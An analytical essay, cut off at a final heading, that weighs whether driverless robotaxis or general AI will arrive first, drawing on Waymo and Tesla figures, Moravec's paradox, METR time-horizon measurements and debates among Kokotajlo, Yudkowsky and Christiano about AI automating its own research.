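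Waymo's record suggests that safer-than-average driving in mapped cities is not AI-complete, meaning that it does not require general intelligence. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and nobody claims that their software is a general intelligence. The company's remote assistants complicate this conclusion, because they provide general intelligence whenever a car requests it. Level 5 driving without human help could still be AI-complete, because the car would have to handle those situations by itself.

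Changes to roads could also make the question less important. Brooks expects autonomous cars to spread partly because cities will adapt their streets to them. He treats this as irrelevant to his own argument, which is about cars on existing roads. But operators could pass the million-rides test on adapted streets even if driving everywhere else remained AI-complete.

### The teenager who learns in 20 hours

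LeCun's case against current AI relies on how quickly people learn to drive. In an early version, quoted in O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun*, a person learns in 15 hours without crashing into anything, while a machine that learns by trial and error has to drive off a cliff 10,000 times before it learns not to. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun put the human figure at 20 hours, compared with hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate human drivers and millions for those that learn from rewards. In his lecture slides, LeCun (2024) listed the comparison among the signs that AI was "nowhere near" human level.

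Yann LeCun believes that machines lack a world model, an internal model of how the world works that would let them predict the results of an action. A human learner who has never driven beside a cliff knows what will happen if she turns the wheel towards it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery. LeCun later left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. He still cites the absence of Level 5 cars as proof that language models do not understand the physical world, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

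The obvious reply is that teenagers already know a lot before they learn to drive. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun agrees and says the real puzzle is how babies acquire so much background knowledge, mostly by watching. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that it is unfair to compare human learners with a network that starts out random, because humans are "fine-tuned on driving" after about two decades of earlier training.

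The post supports this with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the appearance of a simple video game to hide the cues people usually rely on. For example, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks and disguised the surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main cues together, players took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken them less than two. Most of the changes had little effect on a program that learned a related game without such knowledge. Much of people's quick learning therefore comes from what they already know.

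Background knowledge does not close the whole gap, however. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) argues that a teenager needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla, even counting all 16 years of earlier experience. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised software, which is about 333 million hours at 30 mph. That is about 3,700 times the teenager's waking hours and 17 million times as long as 20 hours of lessons.

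Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come to about 9 million hours at the same speed, only 100 times the teenager's experience. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. These comparisons count hours of driving, and the companies probably learn little from most of those hours.

### Whether small networks explain the gap

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the remaining difference to the size of the car's network, which has over 1,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Larger networks usually need fewer examples to reach the same performance. Patel replies that size cannot explain a gap of thousands. He relies on a formula from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how a language model's error L depends on its number of parameters P and its amount of training data D:

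L = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

L∞ is the error that remains however large the network and dataset are, and A, B, α and β are constants. If a developer has split computation optimally between network size and data, an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error.

Patel's limit doesn't necessarily apply to a car, because its network may be much smaller than the best size. Let s be the share of the avoidable error, L − L∞, that comes from the network's limited size. The network then needs (1 − s)^(−1/β) times as much data as an infinitely large one to reach the same error. Chinchilla's estimate of β is about 0.28. The best division of computation between network size and data gives s = 0.45 and a factor of about 8.5, close to Patel's ten. If s is 0.9, the factor is about 3,700.

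A small network could therefore explain a gap as large as Tesla's, but only if its size causes most of the avoidable error. Tesla has not published the figures needed to calculate that share, and the constants for driving may differ from those for language. Waymo found that driving favours much smaller networks than language does, so a car's network may not be so badly undersized.

Steven Byrnes thinks something more basic is missing. In a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he imagines a program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no known algorithm would turn that experience into a human-level driver, because companies would have used it if one did. It would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

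The post's writer agreed that a few ideas were still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's onboard hardware. If this is right, a system that learns to drive from fairly little experience could run in a data centre long before it fitted in a car, which would help general AI more than it would help robotaxis. Byrnes did not accept that size was the reason nobody had built such a system.

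Companies are also trying to give cars some of the teenager's background knowledge. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes a method that first trains a driving network on millions of dashcam clips without human labels. Herau compares this with the sense of the road that people develop as passengers and pedestrians. The training covers less than a childhood does, but it follows LeCun's suggestion that machines should learn by watching.

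LeCun's argument supports driving arriving first more than it supports general AI arriving first. A company can make up for slow learning by collecting enormous amounts of data about one task, and driving changes little from year to year. Patel thinks AI companies can do the same for common office tasks, because they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. But workers in many jobs face new problems every day, and a program that needs thousands of examples of each problem cannot replace them. The remote-worker definition of general AI includes all of these workers, so slow learning should delay that kind of general AI more than it delays driving.

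### The counting argument as a model

Kokotajlo's counting argument, with N skills for driving and M others for general AI, can be stated in terms of dates instead of difficulty. Suppose that AI masters each skill on some date and that each technology arrives with the last of its skills. If the N + M dates are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, every skill is equally likely to be the last. The chance that driving comes after general AI is then

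N / (N + M)

With 5 driving skills and 100 others, this is 5/105, or 4.8%. The result is the same whether skills typically take five years or fifty. The model is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true numbers and real dates are not independent, because faster chips, for example, help with many skills at once.

Driving and general AI probably share some skills, such as recognising objects and predicting what people will do. If they share S skills and the last skill to be developed is one of these, the two technologies arrive together. Driving arrives later only if the last skill is one of the N that only driving needs, which has a probability of N/(N + M + S).

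| Skills for driving only | Shared skills | Skills for general AI only | Driving later | Same time | General AI later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 4.8% | 0% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 95.2% |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 0% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |

Brooks's lower bound is the row with no skills that only driving needs, so driving can't arrive after general AI. The claim that driving is AI-complete is the row with no skills that only general AI needs, so general AI can't arrive after driving. If both claims were true, the two would need the same skills and arrive on the same day.

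In the model, a stricter standard of reliability delays the driving skills, so that AI masters each one d years later than it would if errors did no serious harm. The effect of this delay depends on how the dates of mastery are distributed. The table compares two distributions, each with 5 driving skills, 100 others and no shared skills. In both, the average skill takes 15 years to master before any delay.

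| Delay for driving skills | Driving later, if dates spread evenly over 30 years | Driving later, if a few skills take very long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 years | 33% | 5.4% |
| 5 years | 62% | 6.5% |

In the even case, the last of the 100 general skills arrives after 29.7 years on average and the last of the five driving skills after 25, so delaying driving by five years is enough to reverse the likely order. The other case uses an exponential distribution, in which a skill that AI has not yet mastered has the same chance of arriving each year. The last general skill then arrives after 78 years on average and the last driving skill after 34, so a five-year delay hardly affects the likely order.

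How people divide abilities into skills also affects the result. Splitting every skill into 20 smaller ones leaves the probability at 4.8%, but splitting only the driving skills gives 100 skills on each side and raises it to 50%. This may be reasonable, since merging on a dry motorway and merging in fog may be separate problems for a machine to learn. But office work has similar subdivisions, so a count that lists driving in fine detail and accounting as a single skill would favour general AI from the start.

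## Which tasks machines find hard

The counting argument treats every skill as equally likely to come last. A forecaster who knew which kinds of task are hard for machines could do better. The best-known rule for judging this is Moravec's paradox, which on a quick reading implies that machines will master driving after most intellectual work.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old (quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*).

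*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) traces the pattern to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford first attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level, but any machine roboticists could build to move the pieces was complex and unreliable.

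Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People overlook how difficult perception is because everyone can do it, and they find reasoning hard because they are not very good at it. The observation could be right even if this explanation is wrong. For example, early robots might have failed simply because their computers were too slow.

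He also estimated that average computers in 1991 were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, so at that rate computers would close the millionfold deficit in 40 years, by about 2031. He expected robots to reach the level of reptiles by 2010, small mammals by 2020 and monkeys by 2030. In the 2030s, engineers would combine them with reasoning programs to make a machine with most human abilities.

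Moravec therefore expected capable robots before general AI. He also counted common sense among the things computers were a million times worse at, and most office work needs it. His original claim implies that chess is easier for machines than crossing a room, but not that remote work is easier than driving. His timetable does not include anything like a language model, which has no body and picks up much of its common sense from text.

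### Selected examples

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them, which leaves out two large groups: tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script.

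For example, suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only a tenth of the remaining 200, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82.

One reader replied on AI as Normal Technology that Narayanan was overthinking Moravec's claim, which was never meant to be exhaustive. In the reader's view, Moravec was only pointing out the irony that a simple computer can do things people consider hard, such as chess. That is a fair defence of Moravec, but if his claim covers only a few striking cases, forecasters cannot use it to show whether driving is hard for machines.

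Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on much older abilities, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. These programs did well when someone had specified all the rules but failed in open-ended situations. If the difference between closed and open-ended problems is what matters, driving belongs with law and scientific research. Narayanan also believes that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, but his point about selection does not depend on this.

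In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI trends research group Epoch AI, defends a revised version of the rule. He noticed that a skill's age alone cannot explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that to be hard for machines, a skill must also have been very valuable for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection strongly favored improvements in it.

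Erdil then asked what evolution could have improved. By his figures, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while storing the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to contain a finished ability to see, but it can specify good eyes and a good method of learning to use them. AI systems have worse methods of learning evolutionarily old skills such as sight, but they can sometimes compensate by training on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

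In Erdil's version, a wide gap between the typical and the best performer at a task is a rough sign that AI will master it early, because people are nearly equal at abilities that natural selection has strongly favored. He expects AI to take over the abstract parts of research, software engineering, some kinds of art and parts of management relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

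Driving is not on either of Erdil's lists, and it doesn't fit his rule neatly. Drivers rely on vision, which evolved long ago and is highly developed, but turning a wheel and pressing pedals takes far less dexterity than plumbing. Companies can also record far more driving than any person experiences. The rule gives a fairly clear reason to expect machines to master research before plumbing, but it leaves driving somewhere in between. Erdil says he has less evidence for the rule than he would like.

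Forecasters can also use the paradox to argue for a longer wait. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues that the paradox makes it misguided to extrapolate from AI's progress on reasoning tasks. Its writer gave only about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. This is compatible with Erdil's list, because remote work involves much besides reasoning, such as using images and carrying out long series of actions. Someone who accepts the paradox can therefore still doubt that AI will soon meet Kokotajlo's remote-worker definition.

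*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Moravec's paradox to 19,000 tasks in a US database of occupations. It scores each task on how much performance varies between people, how much unspoken knowledge the task needs, how much data exists and how far current algorithms fall short. Management and science ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The scores assume that the paradox is true, so the ranking cannot confirm it.

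### Rankings that failed

Experts have ranked tasks by difficulty before, with poor results. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Levy and Murnane knew the pattern Moravec had described, and noted that a computer could play good chess by 1964 but nobody had yet programmed one to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl. Their example of a task beyond computers was a left turn against oncoming traffic. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes them as writing that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate a driver's behaviour.

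Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, set out the reasoning in three groups of tasks:

- People can write down the rules, as for issuing a boarding pass.
- A statistical model can estimate the rules from past cases, as for predicting which borrowers will default.
- Nobody can state the rules at all, as for the left turn or for writing a legal brief.

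They included neural networks among the statistical models in the middle group, so they knew that software could learn from examples, but they underestimated how far that would go.

In October 2010, six years after the book, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. This refuted the idea that a computer could not make the turn, but the cars were still far from replacing drivers. The project, now Waymo, did not reach 50,000 paid rides a week until 2024. Levy and Murnane had also hedged their claim, calling the problem enormously difficult "at present" in a longer passage that *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes. Nor did they rank driving as harder or easier than intellectual work, since they put the legal brief beside the left turn.

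Frey and Osborne made a different mistake. They expected computers to take over both legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion. They labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations on their list. The estimates were lower for application developers (4.2%) and mathematicians (4.7%) than for electricians (15%) and airline pilots (18%). Eleven years later, Erdil expected software engineering to be among the jobs automated early and manual trades among those automated late.

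The probabilities have no dates, so electricians' work could still be automated first. But the reversal shows how quickly expert opinion can change when methods change. Similarly, people used to cite computer vision as a prime example of Moravec's paradox, until deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects around 2012. Narayanan points out that researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind that advance before *Mind Children* appeared, but still needed graphics processors to run them on. A ranking from 2024 could go out of date in the same way, so Erdil's list should change a forecast only a little.

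### Data and practice

A rival to the evolutionary explanation is that machines may learn fastest where examples are plentiful and where they can try something, find out at once whether it worked, and try again. Narayanan suggests this as a limit on AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each, but nobody can quickly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments. Programming is closer to chess, because a computer can test a piece of code in seconds and a failure does little harm. Driving is harder to learn this way, because a car cannot learn by crashing and recordings of driving contain few of the most dangerous events.

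Tesla is the standard counterexample, because its customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised software. At ordinary drivers' crash rates, that distance would include about 120 deaths and, by Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, nearly 38,000 injury crashes. Crashes in general are therefore not scarce in Tesla's data, but particular kinds of crash still are. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would appear about 100 times, and one that arises once in 5 billion miles would appear about twice.

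Driving recordings also show the result of only one choice. If a driver takes over and brakes, nobody learns whether the software would have stopped in time. A programming model, by contrast, can write and test a thousand versions of the same function.

Waymo has far more driverless cars in service than Tesla, even though Tesla's customers have covered about 37 times the distance that Waymo's cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. This counts against the idea that a lack of driving data is the main obstacle. A very large number of miles is not enough, but data may still matter, because the two companies also use different sensors, maps and onboard computers.

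Simulation supplies some of the missing practice, because a simulated car can crash any number of times. In 1991 Moravec described a robot that would rehearse making beef Stroganoff in a simulated kitchen and adjust its behaviour each time its simulated elbow hit a cabinet. He expected that building good simulators would take a large community of patient researchers, because a simulator needs a great deal of knowledge that a robot's sensors do not provide. For driving, much of that knowledge concerns what other people will do. Waymo's billions of simulated miles did not prevent its construction-zone errors. A programming model has less of this problem, because it can test its code on a real computer.

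The data explanation gives a better reason than evolution does to expect AI to handle programming and competition mathematics before it can drive reliably. It does not support the same prediction for all intellectual work. Erdil expects data to be especially scarce in management, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. Law has the same problem. Kokotajlo's remote-worker definition covers managers and lawyers as well as programmers, so if the availability of data determines the order, AI could easily master driving before the last of the remote jobs.

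### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the best attempt to measure the difference. METR had previously measured time horizons only for software and research tasks. This study estimated them for other fields, including driving, mostly from published test scores.

METR based its driving estimate on Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps used by Tesla owners. The site tracks how far the cars go between disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software. METR discarded software versions with few miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at a one-hour task.

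If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is

e^(−t/k)

The 50% time horizon is the t at which this equals one half, which is k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Suppose a version goes 200 miles between disengagements. With equal city and highway miles it averages 40 mph, so k is 300 minutes and the horizon is about 208 minutes.

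METR found that Tesla's horizon had doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. At Tesla's rate, a horizon grows by about half in a year and takes five and a half years to grow tenfold, whereas one that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

METR's rate for Tesla is also slow compared with Karpathy's estimate. He put the gain at two or three nines in five years, which would multiply the distance between failures by 100 to 1,000, whereas METR's rate would multiply it by eight. The two figures cover different years and Karpathy's was from memory, but the gap is large enough to suggest that at least one is a poor guide.

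METR found that AI systems' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software and reasoning tasks. One of the computer-use tests, OSWorld, requires a system to operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and moving a mouse. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after a sound plan. This looks like an example of Moravec's paradox, since the systems were better at planning than at clicking accurately. But the time horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, some two years behind. Poor performance on a task therefore does not always mean slow improvement.

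METR warns that each of these results is noisy. Tesla owners may use the software only where they expect it to work well, which makes it look more reliable than it is. If they trust newer versions on harder roads, the software will also seem to improve more slowly than it does. Drivers may take over because they are impatient, not only to avoid danger.

Driving was also the only field where METR used real-world results. Its other figures come from tests that are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier for developers to improve on them. METR does not know whether real work is harder for AI by a constant factor or whether AI improves at it more slowly. If the difference is a constant factor, the doubling times would still be comparable, but if improvement is slower, part of driving's apparent slowness would come from comparing real-world results with test results.

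A deeper problem with treating a long drive as one long task is that it resembles a series of short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks new systems, explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because people could solve them separately. Similarly, the second hour of a drive seldom depends on what the driver worked out in the first, and completing it takes fewer mistakes more than new skills. A long software project, by contrast, usually contains harder problems than a short one. METR's driving horizon therefore measures reliability, while its software horizon measures both reliability and ability.

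METR also acknowledges that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Tesla's supervised, camera-based system is a doubtful proxy for driverless taxis that use lidar and detailed maps. In August 2026, METR's tracking page still referred readers to the 2025 comparison for other fields and listed no driving results among its updates.

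Waymo's figures for 2026 allow a rough substitute. The table applies METR's formula to them, assuming an average of 30 mph.

| Event that counts as a failure | Average distance between events | 50% time horizon, in continuous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote assistance, California | about 200 miles | about 4.6 hours |
| Any collision, California | about 170,000 miles | about 5 months |
| Injury crash, all cities | about 1.5 million miles | about 4 years |

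The rate of improvement depends just as heavily on which event is counted. In Waymo's California figures, which run to the end of September 2026, the rate of assistance stops per mile was the same in the third quarter as in the second, while collisions per mile fell by about 41%. If that fall continued, the distance between collisions would double roughly every four months, as fast as METR's software horizons did in 2025. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, particularly since Waymo's cars were off the freeways for part of it. Still, the quarter's figures give little support to the idea that driverless taxis improve as slowly as METR found Tesla's supervised software did.

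## Automating AI research first

Kokotajlo's indirect route, in which AI first takes over AI research, could change the order in which all other skills arrive. His argument for it has four steps:

1. No task in AI research is harder for a machine than driving safely.
2. Once AI systems do those tasks, AI progress speeds up sharply.
3. The systems that come out of this faster research could build either general AI or robotaxis.
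4. Their owners will build general AI first, because it earns more and faces fewer physical and legal obstacles.

The argument can still hold if one research task is harder to automate than driving, because people can keep doing that task while machines do the rest. The speedup in research then depends on how long the machines have to wait for people.

### Research tasks that might be harder than driving

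Kokotajlo wrote that he would have taken the idea that some research tasks are harder much more seriously four years earlier, before language models had common sense, could comment intelligently on research papers and could write useful code. In the replies to his post, he listed three candidates for such tasks: inventing new paradigms, judging which experiments to run, and carrying out long projects.

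New paradigms matter less if AI advances through many small improvements than if it depends on a few big insights. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this in an online conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected general AI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano saw the history of deep learning as an accumulation of smaller improvements, many of them from different groups. If Christiano is right, a system that is good at finding and testing small improvements could do most of the remaining research, but if Yudkowsky is right, it might stall until somebody has the next big idea.

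Judgement about which experiments to run matters because no laboratory has enough chips to try everything. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, raising that to one in ten is as useful as doubling the number of chips. This judgement is hard to learn by practice because the largest experiments are expensive and a company runs few of them. Small experiments give quicker feedback, but their results do not always hold at a larger scale.

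Kokotajlo doubted that the ability to carry out long projects was strictly necessary, presumably because a person can divide a project into short tasks. This doesn't work for every project. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Research has a clear advantage over driving because a failed attempt usually wastes only time and computing power, so an AI system can try again. Retrying helps less, however, if the system keeps failing at the same tasks. METR found this pattern in an agent based on GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had an independent 50% chance of success, allowing five attempts would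 raise the share of all tasks it completed from 50% to 66%. That share would be 97% if every attempt at every task had the same independent 50% chance. A person or an automatic test would also have to recognise the successful attempt.

Christiano was less sure than Kokotajlo about which is harder. He complained in *Self-driving car bets* that people sometimes treat driving as an easy problem that AI should solve many years before it automates software engineering, and wrote that "we really don't know". That uncertainty is enough reason not to be confident that driving must come first, but it doesn't show that every research task is easier than driving.

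### What METR's time horizons show

METR's tests come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are closer to AI research than to most other office work. In January 2026 METR published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The time horizon at a 50% success rate rose 90-fold in less than three years, from about 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025.

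The speed of the trend depends on the starting date. The table shows METR's three doubling times and the time a horizon would take to grow at each rate, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

| Period | Doubling time | From 320 minutes to 16 hours | From 16 hours to a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 311 days | 663 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 208 days | 443 days |
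| Since 2024 | 89 days | 141 days | 301 days |

The last column is an extrapolation beyond what METR can measure. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Even the figure for Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to 12 hours. METR published these numbers before it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March.

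METR's tests therefore support the claim that AI systems are getting much better at the engineering part of research. They cannot establish whether a system can manage a research project lasting several weeks, which is one of the tasks Kokotajlo suggests may be harder than driving.

The horizon's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, down from 196, which means that its growth rate has more than doubled. This might be a sign that AI is already speeding up its own development, but part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line between them steeper. Developers also trained with more computing power in these years, which could have shortened the doubling time even if people had done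 all the research.

### How much automation would speed up research

The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI systems do a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding, four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish and two weeks of deciding what to try. If AI does all the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. If AI also makes the decisions ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, and research goes about 2.2 times as fast. As long as the experiments still take four weeks, automation cannot make research more than 2.5 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore report that AI wrote all its code, and even that AI led most of its projects,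 without making discoveries ten times as fast.

Better algorithms can shorten the experiments too, which might start a feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the speed of research by g, while the next doubling requires h times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes h/g times as long as the one before. If g is 2 and h is 1.5, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If g is 1.2 and h stays at 1.5, each doubling takes 25% longer, even though AI is speeding up the research. For Kokotajlo's prediction of a sharp acceleration to hold, g must stay above h for some time, or a single gain must be large enough to matter by itself. METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, not g or h.

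In 2021, Christiano gave a different reason to expect a gradual start. He proposed treating "make further AI progress without human input" as a task like any other, at which AI would get steadily better. When AI overtakes people at this task, it should improve itself about as fast as people had been improving it. If it could do so much faster, it would have overtaken them earlier. For example, suppose that people need 12 months for some advance, and that the time AI would need by itself falls from ten years to five, then two, then one. At that point, the two together would need about six months if their efforts simply add up. Progress would then be twice as fast, with more acceleration to come, but it would not have jumped suddenly.

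This reasoning is weaker if a single missing skill holds AI back. A system that cannot judge which experiments are worth running might make almost no progress on its own until it acquires that judgement, and then make a great deal. People can make this jump smaller by supplying the judgement in the meantime, and laboratories have strong reason to use their help.

### What the owners would build

One of Kokotajlo's readers compared the finances of chatbot and robotaxi companies. A chatbot has to be worth only $20 a month to a customer, and about 4 million subscribers at that price would cover spending of $1 billion a year. A robotaxi earns only the difference between the fare and the cost of the ride, and the operator also has to pay for depots and staff in each city, so it needs a large fleet before it makes a profit.

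This explains why a new company would start with software, but a large one may not have to choose. Alphabet owns both Waymo and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, so it could use the same research system for both. The networks in Waymo's cars are small compared with language models, so improving them should take a modest share of Alphabet's computing power. The owners' preference for general AI would delay robotaxis only if chips or staff were so scarce that driving got almost none.

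A research system also has to become general before it meets the remote-worker definition, and people disagree about how large that step is. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, thought in 2021 that a program that was really good at programming or proving theorems would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". If he was right, very little else could happen in between. But METR compared fields and found far shorter time horizons for operating ordinary programs with a mouse than for writing software, so a system could be excellent at research and still fail at much routine office work.

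METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate any job with an eight-hour day. It bases its horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to them, like contractors on their first day, and experienced employees are often much faster. Most of its tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that need human judgement. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it scored their work as a whole rather than only with automatic tests.

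This evidence falls well short of showing that AI in 2026 can replace any remote worker, though AI may be closer to automating the engineering side of AI research. Some people already call it general AI or more, usually because it can do such a wide range of tasks. LeCun objects that there are still no fully self-driving cars. The remote-worker definition gives another reason for doubt, since it covers many tasks that METR's tests leave out.

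### Yudkowsky's guess

Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that general AI might come before self-driving cars was part of an argument about the economy. He and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, were discussing how governments would respond to AI. Ngo asked about a world that had gone through a century's worth of change in a decade and become ten times richer. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect anything close to this, and added, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized."

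He later called this "incautiously put". In a comment dated 14 November, he suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". The second is considerably stronger, because even a very tentative guess usually implies a probability a little above 50%, while someone can be unsurprised by an event they gave a 20% chance.

Yudkowsky based the remark on regulation rather than on the difficulty of driving. He thought that whoever built general AI could also build a self-driving car if they wanted to, but that getting it approved and deployed in time was "quite another matter". More broadly, he thought that regulation holds back the economy more than a lack of technology does. He argued that AI that could design a vaccine in a day would change little, because people can already design vaccines quickly and the delay comes afterwards.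 Scott Alexander explains the remark in the same way in his essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writing that a government can be slow to approve cars but that a catastrophe can happen without its approval. Ngo agreed that regulation was a serious problem but did not think it was severe enough to have this effect.

The remark also does not depend on AI automating its own research. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from the same month, Yudkowsky said that simple systems had improved with added computing power much faster than he had expected, so he could imagine AI reaching or passing the human level before it began to improve itself. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up first and lead to general AI before reliable autonomous driving, but Yudkowsky's view allows the same order without that speedup.

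### Christiano's view of the economy

Christiano expected AI to change the economy visibly before it became powerful enough to end human control. In his best-known version of this claim, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Several years of extraordinary growth would therefore come before the most abrupt change, and cheap driverless transport would be a natural part of that growth. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in September 2021, soon after the conversation with Ngo.

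They used the history of flight to explain their views. As Cotra described Christiano's position, new technologies start as poor prototypes and have large effects only after years of investment. On this view, AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight had already happened, and companies were now developing the equivalent of airliners. Yudkowsky thought general AI would itself be the first flight. Earlier machines had failed to fly, then one flew, and people who studied travel trends would not have predicted it.

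Both sides accepted that AI would eventually speed up AI research. Carl Shulman, who was closer to Christiano's view, expected growing feedback from AI to chips and software to accelerate progress wildly at that stage, but he doubted that a single unusually large leap in algorithms would happen at the same time. Kokotajlo's indirect route is therefore compatible with either account of the economy. It favours general AI over robotaxis most clearly if the acceleration is so fast that companies have no time to use each new ability before the next arrives.

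Christiano and colleagues also discussed what each side would count as evidence for the other's view. Yudkowsky said that spending $50 billion on one model would feel a little more like Christiano's world, and $10 trillion much more so. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. He also expected single clever ideas to matter less as the field grew, and said he would soon be surprised if one improved results more than a fourfold increase in computing power would. He conceded that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was evidence against his view. By his reading of the original paper, it had been equivalent to about 100 times more computing power in English-to-German translation and ten times more in English-to-French.

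### What commercial robotaxis change

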